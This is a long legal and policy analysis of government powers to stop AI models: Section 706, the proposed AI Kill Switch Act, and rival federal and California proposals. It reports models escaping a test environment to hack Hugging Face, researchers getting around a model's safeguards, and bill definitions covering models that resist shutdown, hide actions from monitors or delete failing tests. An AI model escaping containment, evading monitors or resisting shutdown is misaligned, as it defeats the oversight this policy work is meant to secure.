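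Approval would need three-fifths of each chamber, or 261 votes in a full House and 60 in a full Senate, plus a quarter of the minority party in each. If Congress refused, the President could not issue another order unless the circumstances were completely different. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, also lists compensation for providers and their customers, legal protection for companies that obey, and a Government Accountability Office review within 90 days of any action.

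Compensating customers would make a President think carefully before closing a network on which millions of businesses depend. The voting rule is more questionable because it would apply to every action under Section 706. A wartime order giving hospitals priority would expire as quickly as a national shutdown, and two-fifths of one chamber could stop either. A better bill would make it harder to close a network than to give emergency calls priority.

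Congress did not enact the bill. Section 706 still has the triggers and penalties that Congress had given it by 1951.

### Would Section 706 cover an AI provider?

The scope of the President's power under Section 706 depends mainly on what counts as wire communication. The *Communications Act of 1934* defines it as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by cable or a similar connection between the points of origin and reception. The definition includes facilities, equipment and services "incidental to such transmission", such as those that receive, forward and deliver communications. Section 706(d) applies to any facility or station for wire communication under U.S. jurisdiction, even if its owner isn't a carrier.

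The cables that connect an AI data center to its users easily fit this definition because they carry written questions and answers. It would make little difference whether a telephone company or the AI provider owned them. If the President proclaimed a threat of war and ordered the cables closed, the provider could dispute the reasons but would struggle to argue that Section 706 does not cover them.

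Regulators already reach some data centers through their network connections. In 2026, the FCC suggested barring carriers from interconnecting with data centers owned by companies on its list of national security threats, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026). The proposal would restrict which data centers carriers may connect to, but would not regulate the computing inside them.

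It is less clear whether the data center itself is a wire facility. The government could point out that the data center's machines receive each request and send each answer over a cable, and that no one could communicate with the model without them. The definition includes services as well as hardware, and it doesn't require a facility to be used only for communication. The government would also cite the wide latitude that courts gave Presidents in the First World War.

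The AI provider could answer that this reverses the meaning of "incidental". The cables and routers carry the message, while the chips that run the model process it once it arrives. If receiving a message by cable were enough, every bank, factory and home computer on the internet would be a wire communication facility. In 2010, the Senate committee doubted that Section 706 allowed orders to an electricity plant, even though such plants also use computer networks.

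The provider has the better argument about the chips, although the routers inside the building are probably covered. The two are hard to separate in practice. Subsection (d) lets the government close a facility and remove its equipment, and officials might claim that the whole building is one facility. In an emergency, they could act on that claim long before a judge ruled on it.

Whether Section 706 covers AI data centers would also affect how much constitutional power the President could claim when seizing one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court rejected Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has granted it and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. The government would start in the strongest position if Section 706 covers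 data centers, but otherwise the seizure would look much more like Truman's.

The model is even harder to fit into the statute, because its weights are a file, which is neither a facility nor a station. The government's best argument is that the servers holding the file are part of a communications facility's "apparatus and equipment", so a department that controlled the facility could also control what runs on the servers. But the text gives no power to order engineers to retrain the model or remove its safety rules. Section 706 would therefore give a President who wanted the military to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions little more than a disputed claim to the servers.

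Subsection (a) would not give government requests priority inside an AI service, because it applies only to carriers. A carrier offers to transmit every customer's messages unchanged, whereas an AI provider answers them and can choose its customers and set limits on use. A priority order could speed up a government request on its way to the data center, but the request could still wait there for an available chip.

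The government might prefer to use the radio power because it applies in more kinds of emergency. Computers emit some radio energy, and the FCC regulates those emissions, so AI chips are arguably devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". The President could then change the emission rules for them after proclaiming any national emergency. The radio power would not let the President close the data center, because its servers are not radio stations or useful navigational aids. An order closing mobile towers would stop many people from reaching the model, but would also cut off their calls.

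### What an order could achieve

Suppose a foreign military is using an AI model to attack American power companies. The provider runs the model in four American data centers and one in Ireland. The President proclaims a threat of war and orders network companies to disconnect the four American sites.

The order could work within minutes if the companies cooperated. But the provider's software might automatically send the attackers' requests to Ireland, so officials would also have to ask the provider to stop that. Agents already running in the American data centers could keep working on files stored there but could no longer reach outside systems. Other businesses that used the same cables would lose service, possibly including a hospital or one of the power companies under attack.

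Closing the data centers would also stop the agents, but it has a weaker legal basis and could harm even more of the cloud host's customers. Under temporary government control, officials could turn off one model and leave everything else running, though they would probably need the provider's engineers to do it. A cooperative provider could suspend the attackers' accounts itself, without closing any network.

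JURIST's commentary warns that a President could also use Section 706 to pressure mobile companies to drop certain content by threatening to shut down their networks. An AI provider would face similar pressure if its cloud host feared losing its own network connections. The host might decide that dropping the provider was cheaper than testing the law in court.

Such an order would mostly not affect a downloaded open-weight model. Officials could close the cables of a known company that offered the model to the public, but a copy can run on a disconnected computer without any communications facility. Section 706 also doesn't make it a crime to possess or copy the file. Closing every internet connection in the country would stop further downloads, but it would cause enormous harm and leave existing copies working.

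The President could not use Section 706 to close the Irish data center, because the power over wire communications applies only within American jurisdiction. Officials could close the American ends of undersea cables, or take control of internet providers and block the service's addresses. Users abroad would keep access, and some Americans could get around address blocking by routing traffic through another country. The government would need cooperation from the provider, its host or Irish authorities to turn off the Irish copy.

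## Proposed powers to order an AI model slowed or shut down

Section 706 lets the President close cables and radio stations, but it gives no clear power to turn off a single AI model. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. By early December, three other proposals in Congress and a set of recommendations in California included similar powers, but none had become law.

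### Two incidents before the bill

About a week before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to run on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI had been testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had prompted them to find complex ways into computer systems. The models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was strengthening the protections around its training and tests.

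The other incident began in June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

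In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors describe the use of export law as awkward and present their bill as a response to both incidents. Lieu said the government should not have to improvise like this. Whether the bill would have applied to either incident depends on its definitions.

### Which companies would need an off switch

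The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that runs a covered model, or a system containing one, and offers it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A large software maker that builds its products on someone else's model could therefore need its own off switch.

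A model is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If those prices fall, an existing model might drop out of the definition without becoming any safer. CISA could correct this when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The FCC, by comparison, took nearly four years to revise its priority rules.

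The bill would do little about open-weight models. A developer that only publishes weights for download may not be offering a service, and a small company that hosts a copy would fall below the revenue threshold. When CISA updates the definitions, it would have to consider how companies make their weights available, so it could try to cover more of these companies. The bill still wouldn't reach downloaded copies.

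Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, so that the model no longer answers requests
2. Cut off all users
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
4. Shut the model down

The bill doesn't specify how a shutdown differs from stopping inference. A shutdown might also cover training or the company's internal use of the model.

A separate list covers milder measures, including slowing the model's responses, limiting access or computing power, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The bill only tells CISA to consider requiring such measures, although its sponsors say it would establish this graduated system and require companies to be able to slow a model. CISA could therefore require only a complete off switch, even though a hospital would often need a gentler measure.

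There is also a generous exception for violations caused by technical defects, which don't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late form, but the exception also appears to cover an off switch that fails during an emergency.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

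- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the model, or interference with one
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- A loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

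The bill's examples of lost control include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. But the general definition is very broad. If a programmer asks a model to fix some software and the model deletes the test that shows the software is broken, it has arguably pursued the unintended goal of making the test result look good. The Secretary could call that a loss of control. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

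The breadth is useful because officials wouldn't have to wait for ten deaths. If a model hid its actions from a monitoring system, they could act before it hurt anyone, but they would still have to wait for something to happen. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the bill, however, a credible risk only affects which capabilities CISA might require companies to build, and isn't grounds for an order. If researchers discovered that a model could design a dangerous virus, but nobody had yet tried to use it that way, the Secretary would probably have no power under the bill to stop the model.

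### An order from start to finish

If the Secretary determined that a model had evaded its monitoring system, the Secretary could order its provider to shut the model down. The Secretary would have to act through CISA's director and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement or a judge's.

The provider must comply as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which investigators would need, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. It must also tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. CISA then verifies compliance, through an on-site inspection if necessary. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

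The bill doesn't say how the provider should check that an order is genuine. The government's procedure for shutting down mobile networks includes such a check, and CISA's rules should too.

If the provider objects, it has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, so a provider that files at the last moment should have an answer by noon the following Monday. If the Secretary doesn't respond, the petition fails.

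The provider can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within the first 60 days, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. Courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case. A suspension could matter more to the provider than the final judgment, because the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

A week's shutdown would cost OpenAI about $480 million in revenue if half its revenue depended on the model in question and customers couldn't use another OpenAI model instead. This estimate assumes the company earns about $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, which was its rate at the end of November 2026 according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. The bill provides no compensation to the company or its customers, even if the Secretary turns out to have been wrong.

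The bill also sets no end date for the order and no test for when a model may return. The order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it. The 2020 proposal to reform Section 706 would have made a shutdown expire within days unless Congress approved it. A fixed expiry suits AI less well, because a dangerous model doesn't become safe after a few days. A better rule would make the Secretary renew the order every two weeks with current evidence, and let the provider apply to restart a corrected version.

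### Whether the fines are large enough

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Failing to maintain the off switch, or breaking the bill's other rules, could cost up to $2 million a day.

For OpenAI, $20 million is about 15 percent of a day's revenue. If the forbidden model brought in $60 million a day, the company would take in more by running it and paying the fine than by obeying. The smallest company the bill covers has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. The fine equals a full day's revenue only for a company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion. Basing the fine on the model's revenue would treat large and small companies more evenly.

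OpenAI probably wouldn't make that calculation, though, because the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the order, and executives who defied the court would risk contempt. Customers and investors might also leave. DHS could impose the fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Section 706, by contrast, relies mainly on the threat of prison.

### Whether the bill would have covered the OpenAI incident

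The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Without this exclusion, a company that tested whether its model would resist being shut down could receive a shutdown order if the model did resist, which would discourage useful research.

OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered its incident. The models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The evaluation imitated real attacks to find out how dangerous the models were, much as the bill's definition of red-teaming describes. Even if it didn't meet every part of that definition, it was surely "structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could add that the models were pursuing the goal it had given them, to break into systems, and merely attacked the wrong target.

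The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the models had escaped. Hugging Face's systems were not part of the test, and the company had not agreed to take part. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific term before it, so "other structured testing" should also mean controlled testing. OpenAI also plainly did not intend its models to attack another business.

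The government's argument is better, at least for what the models did after they escaped. An exclusion meant to protect safe experiments shouldn't protect a failed one that harms someone else. But OpenAI's argument is strong enough to cause a legal dispute during an emergency. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, ten days before its introduction, so the sponsors may have written the exclusion before they knew about the hack.

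The bill covers companies that make their technology available to others, as OpenAI plainly does, but it is less clear whether an order could apply to a model the company has not released. Congress could resolve both points by stating that the exclusion ends when a model affects any system outside the test, and that orders can cover unreleased models. Clarifying the bill has become more important since July. By November, California's governor was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

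The bill almost certainly would not have covered the June incident. The Amazon researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but the reports mention no deaths, major losses, concealment or resistance to a shutdown. A person bypassing a model's safeguards is also different from a model changing its own. The Commerce Department would have needed another law to restrict the two models.

### How early the other proposals would let officials act

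The FRONTIER Act would have suited the June incident better because it would let officials act on a danger before anything happened. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the original version, H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the House referred it to committee on the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. H.R. 9925 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

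Such an order could stop a company from developing a model, using it internally or offering it to the public, so it would cover unreleased models. It would also apply to smaller companies. The LessWrong commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill counts anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations as a frontier developer, whatever their revenue.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a minor provision that resembles telephone emergency planning. Each large developer would have to give the government a main contact and two alternates, and renew the details at least once a year. The contacts are meant for inquiries, but an official with an urgent order would also need them.

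Trahan has since revised her bill, FRONTIER, without the formal support of her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards.

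Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19, then released a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used or released it. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

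The draft would also let the government slow AI development. Regulators could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research. By contrast, slowing a model's responses under the Kill Switch bill would affect today's users but not development of the next model.

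The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that 18 months is too slow for AI. For more than a year, the Secretary might also have to decide whether to stop a model without most of the testing system that should inform the decision.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The government could then keep a model off the market without an emergency. But approval before release doesn't help much if a model becomes dangerous later, for instance because users discover a new way around its safeguards. The regulator would then need the power to withdraw the license quickly.

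### California's recommendations

California may act before Congress does. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an AI model shut down immediately in an emergency. Under *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would also have to develop containment procedures for shutting down their models, and those procedures would have to be verified. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

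The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom wants Congress to adopt the framework too, or at least treat it as a minimum.

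A California order could have effects far outside the state. If a company couldn't turn off a model in California alone, it might have to turn it off for everyone, as Anthropic cut off Americans to comply with an order about foreigners. A hospital in Ohio could lose its software because of a decision by officials Ohio voters didn't choose.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. In October it confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would let a judge in Washington block a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the judge could do so only if there were an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports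 that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

The figures in Anthropic's draft apply to harm that might happen, while the ten deaths or $100 million in Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch bill apply to harm that has already occurred. The two are therefore not directly comparable, although Anthropic's figures look much stricter. In theory, a judge could act under Anthropic's draft before anyone was hurt, but it would be hard to prove in court that a disaster was imminent when the best evidence might be a few worrying test results. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two after an emergency order would be a better compromise than requiring it beforehand.

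Other proposals leave the trigger vague. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" depend on judgment and don't specify what evidence would satisfy them. It recommends defining observable signs in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment. The criticism is fair, although no list could anticipate every danger. Regulators could publish examples of what would and wouldn't justify an order, and require a written finding for cases the examples don't cover.

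The table compares the proposals with Section 706. The FRONTIER entries come from the July version. A dash means the table has no entry, though the proposal may still have a rule on the point.

| | Section 706 | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War for priority orders, a proclaimed emergency for radio, war or the threat of it for wire | A covered incident that has already occurred | Serious and immediate danger, or unacceptable danger before release | No approval for release | Imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency |
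| Decider | President | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department regulator | Secretary of Commerce | The state |
| Permitted orders | Give priority, close a facility or take it over | Any proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Halt a model or block its release | Block a release | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Immediate shutdown |
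| Duration | Wire powers end by six months after the war or threat, radio powers have no end date | No end date | — | — | — | — |
| Compensation | Only if the government uses or controls the facility | None | — | — | — | — |
| Review | No prior approval, and courts have deferred heavily | Petition within 48 hours, decision within 5 days, court review if sought within 60 days | — | — | — | — |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000 for a company and a year in prison for a person, more for hostile intent | Up to $20 million a day | Civil penalties | — | Up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules | — |

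Section 706 has the vaguest triggers but the most drastic remedies. The Kill Switch bill defines both more precisely and gives companies a faster way to object. However, Section 706 requires the President to eventually reopen a closed wire facility, and the bill has no such requirement for a model the Secretary shuts down.

### People who depend on the model

A shutdown would harm people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about businesses, and it applies even more strongly to hospitals and utilities. The Kill Switch bill only partly addresses this concern. CISA must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes rules about companies' capabilities, but the Secretary's orders need only be proportionate to the incident. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm that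 an order itself would cause.

Measures milder than a shutdown can be justified by weaker evidence. Suppose shutting down a model would cost its users $200 million a day, and leaving it alone could lead to a disaster costing $10 billion. A one-day shutdown is worth the cost only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 2 percentage points. If the danger comes from the model's ability to operate external systems, disabling that ability might prevent the same disaster for $20 million, which would be worthwhile for a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. An emergency department could then keep using the model to summarize patients' notes while staff ordered tests themselves.

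The estimate assumes that the milder measure works. A model that has already hidden its actions from monitors might get around a partial restriction, and an earlier version might have the same defect. Officials should therefore be able to order a complete shutdown, but should have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

A hospital may not receive the provider's notice unless the maker of its software passes it on. The bill lets the provider send the notice after the order, and requires no delay between the two. When the danger isn't immediate, a delay of even 30 minutes would let a hospital finish urgent work and switch to its backup. Companies that rely on a model should also find out what would stop working without it. Bureau of AI suggests that they run exercises in which they disable each important AI system and record how long the shutdown takes and what else fails.

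### Wrongful use and the sponsors' replies

Officials could also abuse the power. The third capability in the Kill Switch bill is to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky, even if the risk is only a violation of the provider's terms of service. An order issued after a covered incident could include this measure, so the Secretary might try to cut off a newspaper or a political campaign along with the actual attackers. The order would have to be proportionate, but the definition of lost control is so broad that the Secretary could easily find a covered incident.

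The administration could use the mere threat of an order to pressure a company. The Pentagon had already used the threat of other powers in its contract dispute with Anthropic. A company that might lose $480 million in a week, with no compensation, would have good reason to settle an unrelated disagreement with the administration. The public might learn little about it, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from public records laws. Congress would receive a report only if the Secretary issued an order. A short deadline for that report, with a public summary, would help.

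The bill's supporters reply that control makes it easier to trust AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that companies able to shut down their agents would win customers. Moran said AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. These are good arguments for an off switch but weaker ones for letting one cabinet secretary decide when to use it. The poll result, as the office describes it, covered only the capability.

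The June incident gives Lieu a stronger reply, because it showed that officials who are worried enough will restrict a model without a law designed for the purpose. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation. A statute with defined incidents, deadlines and a court to appeal to would be an improvement on how officials acted in June. But the Kill Switch bill doesn't restrict the use of export controls, so an official who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still use those controls instead.

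## What legal footing the duties need, and who would enforce them

When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export law because it had no statute written for dangerous AI models. The government rarely has to improvise like this with telephone companies, which it can require to report outages, repair a hospital's line first and prepare to carry a rival's customers. But that authority comes from features of the telephone business that AI providers mostly don't share.

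### Why the government can bind carriers

Most of that authority comes from Title II of the Communications Act, which governs common carriers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit explained in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that Congress took the idea from earlier laws on railroads and public utilities. Common carriers must charge reasonable, non-discriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to their networks, and pay into a federal fund that supports universal service. A rule about which line to repair first is a modest addition to these duties.

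Mobile carriers also need FCC licenses to use radio frequencies, and the FCC can attach conditions to the licenses. A carrier that defied those conditions would put its whole business at risk. An AI provider needs no federal license to offer a model to the public, so it has nothing comparable to lose.

It also helps that carriers have had a long time to get used to federal supervision. The FCC had a priority system for leased long-distance lines by 1967, two decades before Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP). By contrast, California's incident reporting law for AI developers has been in force only since January 2026.

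### Permission to favor emergency users

Without TSP, a law firm could have complained that its carrier broke the ban on unreasonable preferences by repairing a hospital's line first. When the FCC created the program in 1988, it said the essential purpose was to remove that risk. Its wireless rules similarly give a carrier that follows them prima facie evidence that its priority treatment is lawful, which a challenger would have to rebut.

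AI providers don't need permission to give some customers priority, because they may already choose their customers and treat them differently. OpenAI, for example, could put hospitals ahead of advertising agencies. The FCC acknowledged in 1988 that private services, meaning those that no common carrier offers, would not need the protection of the Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) system.

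This freedom removes a legal obstacle, but it also gives the government less to bargain with. Carriers had a reason to accept the FCC's priority rules because the rules protected them from complaints. The FCC can't offer AI providers anything similar, so the government would have to pay them for priority or persuade Congress to require it.

A provider could still breach its own contracts by giving priority to emergency users. If it has sold guaranteed capacity to an advertising agency and gives that capacity to a hospital after an earthquake, the agency could sue. The provider should therefore write an emergency exception into its standard terms before it joins a priority program.

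### Telecommunications services and information services

A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information via telecommunications. When a nurse reads a patient's notes to a colleague over the phone, the network delivers the nurse's words, whereas a model asked to summarize those notes generates new text.

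For almost 20 years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the FCC classified internet access as an information service. It dropped that classification in 2015 so that it could impose net neutrality rules, restored it in 2018 and dropped it again in 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the first two decisions even though they contradicted each other, because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024.

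In January 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit therefore looked for the best reading itself. It held that broadband companies offer an information service because they give customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. A telephone company, by contrast, transmits what a speaker creates.

The ruling makes it very hard to treat AI providers as carriers. The court found that companies that deliver other people's web pages aren't carriers, and a company whose machines write the answers is even less likely to be one. The court also noted everyone in the case agreed that online services such as Netflix and Google are information services, and it quoted an FCC list of examples that included machine learning. Nobody had disputed the point, so the remark is not a ruling on AI, but the FCC would struggle to argue the opposite now.

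The FCC also has "ancillary" authority over matters closely connected to the services Congress told it to regulate, and it has used this authority to regulate internet telephony. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that this authority doesn't extend to AI, because the appeals court in Washington has ruled out using it for what happens before or after a transmission. A model processes a request after it arrives and before the answer is sent, so the processing falls outside both transmissions.

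Public Knowledge doubts that AI is still an information service, because such a service must reach users "via telecommunications". AI reaches them via broadband, which the Sixth Circuit says is itself an information service. The argument is clever but hard to reconcile with the court's opinion, which accepted that online services are information services. The FCC lacks authority whether or not AI is an information service.

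The FCC has been looking for authority over AI, mainly to override state laws. In July 2025, the White House assigned it to review those laws (Neenan, 2025, *FCC Reviewing State AI Laws Under White House Plan*). That September, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said it would explore whether it could block "heavy handed" ones, but experts quoted in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) doubted that it could. A December executive order told the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Carr later said the FCC would open a proceeding on the standard and that he was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

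Anna Gomez, a Democratic FCC commissioner, called the agency's jurisdiction "dubious at best," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democrat, Public Interest Groups Challenge Legality of White House AI Directive* (2025). Twenty-two states, including Arizona and California, and the District of Columbia agreed in *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), which calls AI "a classic information service" and compares it to software, which the FCC has never tried to regulate.

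The states are probably right, but their argument also works against a federal outage rule. An agency can override state law only in areas it has the power to regulate. If the FCC lacks that power over AI providers, it can't stop California from requiring incident reports from them, and it can't require outage reports from them either. The FCC still has authority over carriers that use AI. If a model managing AT&T's network cut off enough customers, AT&T would have to report the outage like any other.

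### Which agency should have the job

Congress would have to create most of the duties, and it could give them to any of several agencies.

| Route | Relevant experience | Condition in late 2026 | Power over AI providers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | Outage reports, disaster reports, roaming rules | An established public safety bureau, but little experience with AI models | Almost none |
| CISA | Priority programs, joint center with carriers | Many vacancies and an acting director | Mostly contracts and voluntary cooperation |
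| Commerce Department | Model testing, export controls, priority orders | A small testing center with no permanent leader | Export controls, and priority orders while the Defense Production Act lasts |
| Contracts | GETS and WPS | Depends on the agency's budget | Whatever the provider agrees to |

The FCC knows the most about making companies report failures and investigating the causes. Its staff's account of the 2024 AT&T outage is better than any public account of an AI outage. However, its fines are slow to take effect. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld its process for fining AT&T and Verizon 8–1, but only because an FCC fine states the agency's views and doesn't settle the dispute. The companies therefore don't have to pay right away (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines*, 2026), and the government has to sue to collect the money (Roll Call,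 *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process*, 2026). Any agency that fined an AI company could face the same delay, so for urgent duties it would also need the power to ask a court for an immediate order.

*An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (Hundt, 2026) proposes a new law on the scale of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and an expert agency to work closely with AI companies. The law would give the companies predictable rules and help protect their work from theft. A separate auction would match data center developers with communities willing to host them in return for benefits such as cheap, clean power. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, considers it nearly certain that Congress will pass some law on AI companies, probably after the current Congress ends.

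Hundt doesn't say that the new agency should be the FCC, and the proposal doesn't cover priority access or outages. But it addresses a real problem, which is that an AI company clearly has too many offices to call in an emergency. About a dozen agencies have named roles in AI policy, and more than a dozen congressional committees oversee some part of it. Hundt got the count of agencies from Claude, so it needs checking.

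Another advantage of a commission like the FCC used to be that a President couldn't easily control it. Hundt points out that the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* lets the President remove any member of such a commission. He regrets the loss of bipartisanship even more than the loss of independence, because commissioners from the other party used to push the chair toward rules that both sides could accept.

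CISA already enrolls many of the hospitals, utilities and emergency offices that an AI priority scheme would serve. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making CISA the lead agency for AI. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give AI companies access to federal services and tools, but it wouldn't by itself let CISA order anyone to report an outage. A bipartisan bill would strengthen CISA's coordination with technology companies and create a review board for cyber and AI matters (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). If the board investigated AI outages and published its findings, it could fill the role that FCC staff filled for AT&T's.

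CISA's weakness is that it has lost so many staff. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead it.

The Commerce Department knows more about the models. Its testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has voluntary agreements with leading AI companies to assess their models. But no statute sets out the center's duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so a future administration could abandon them without Congress's approval.

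The center also gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Supporters think this could bring the center more attention and money, while critics fear that politics will influence its findings.

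Officials elsewhere in the department have much stronger powers. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the June controls on Anthropic were the first that the United States had applied directly to model weights. Yet an executive order that same month set up a voluntary framework for AI developers and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, so a company that read only the order would not have expected to need an export license.

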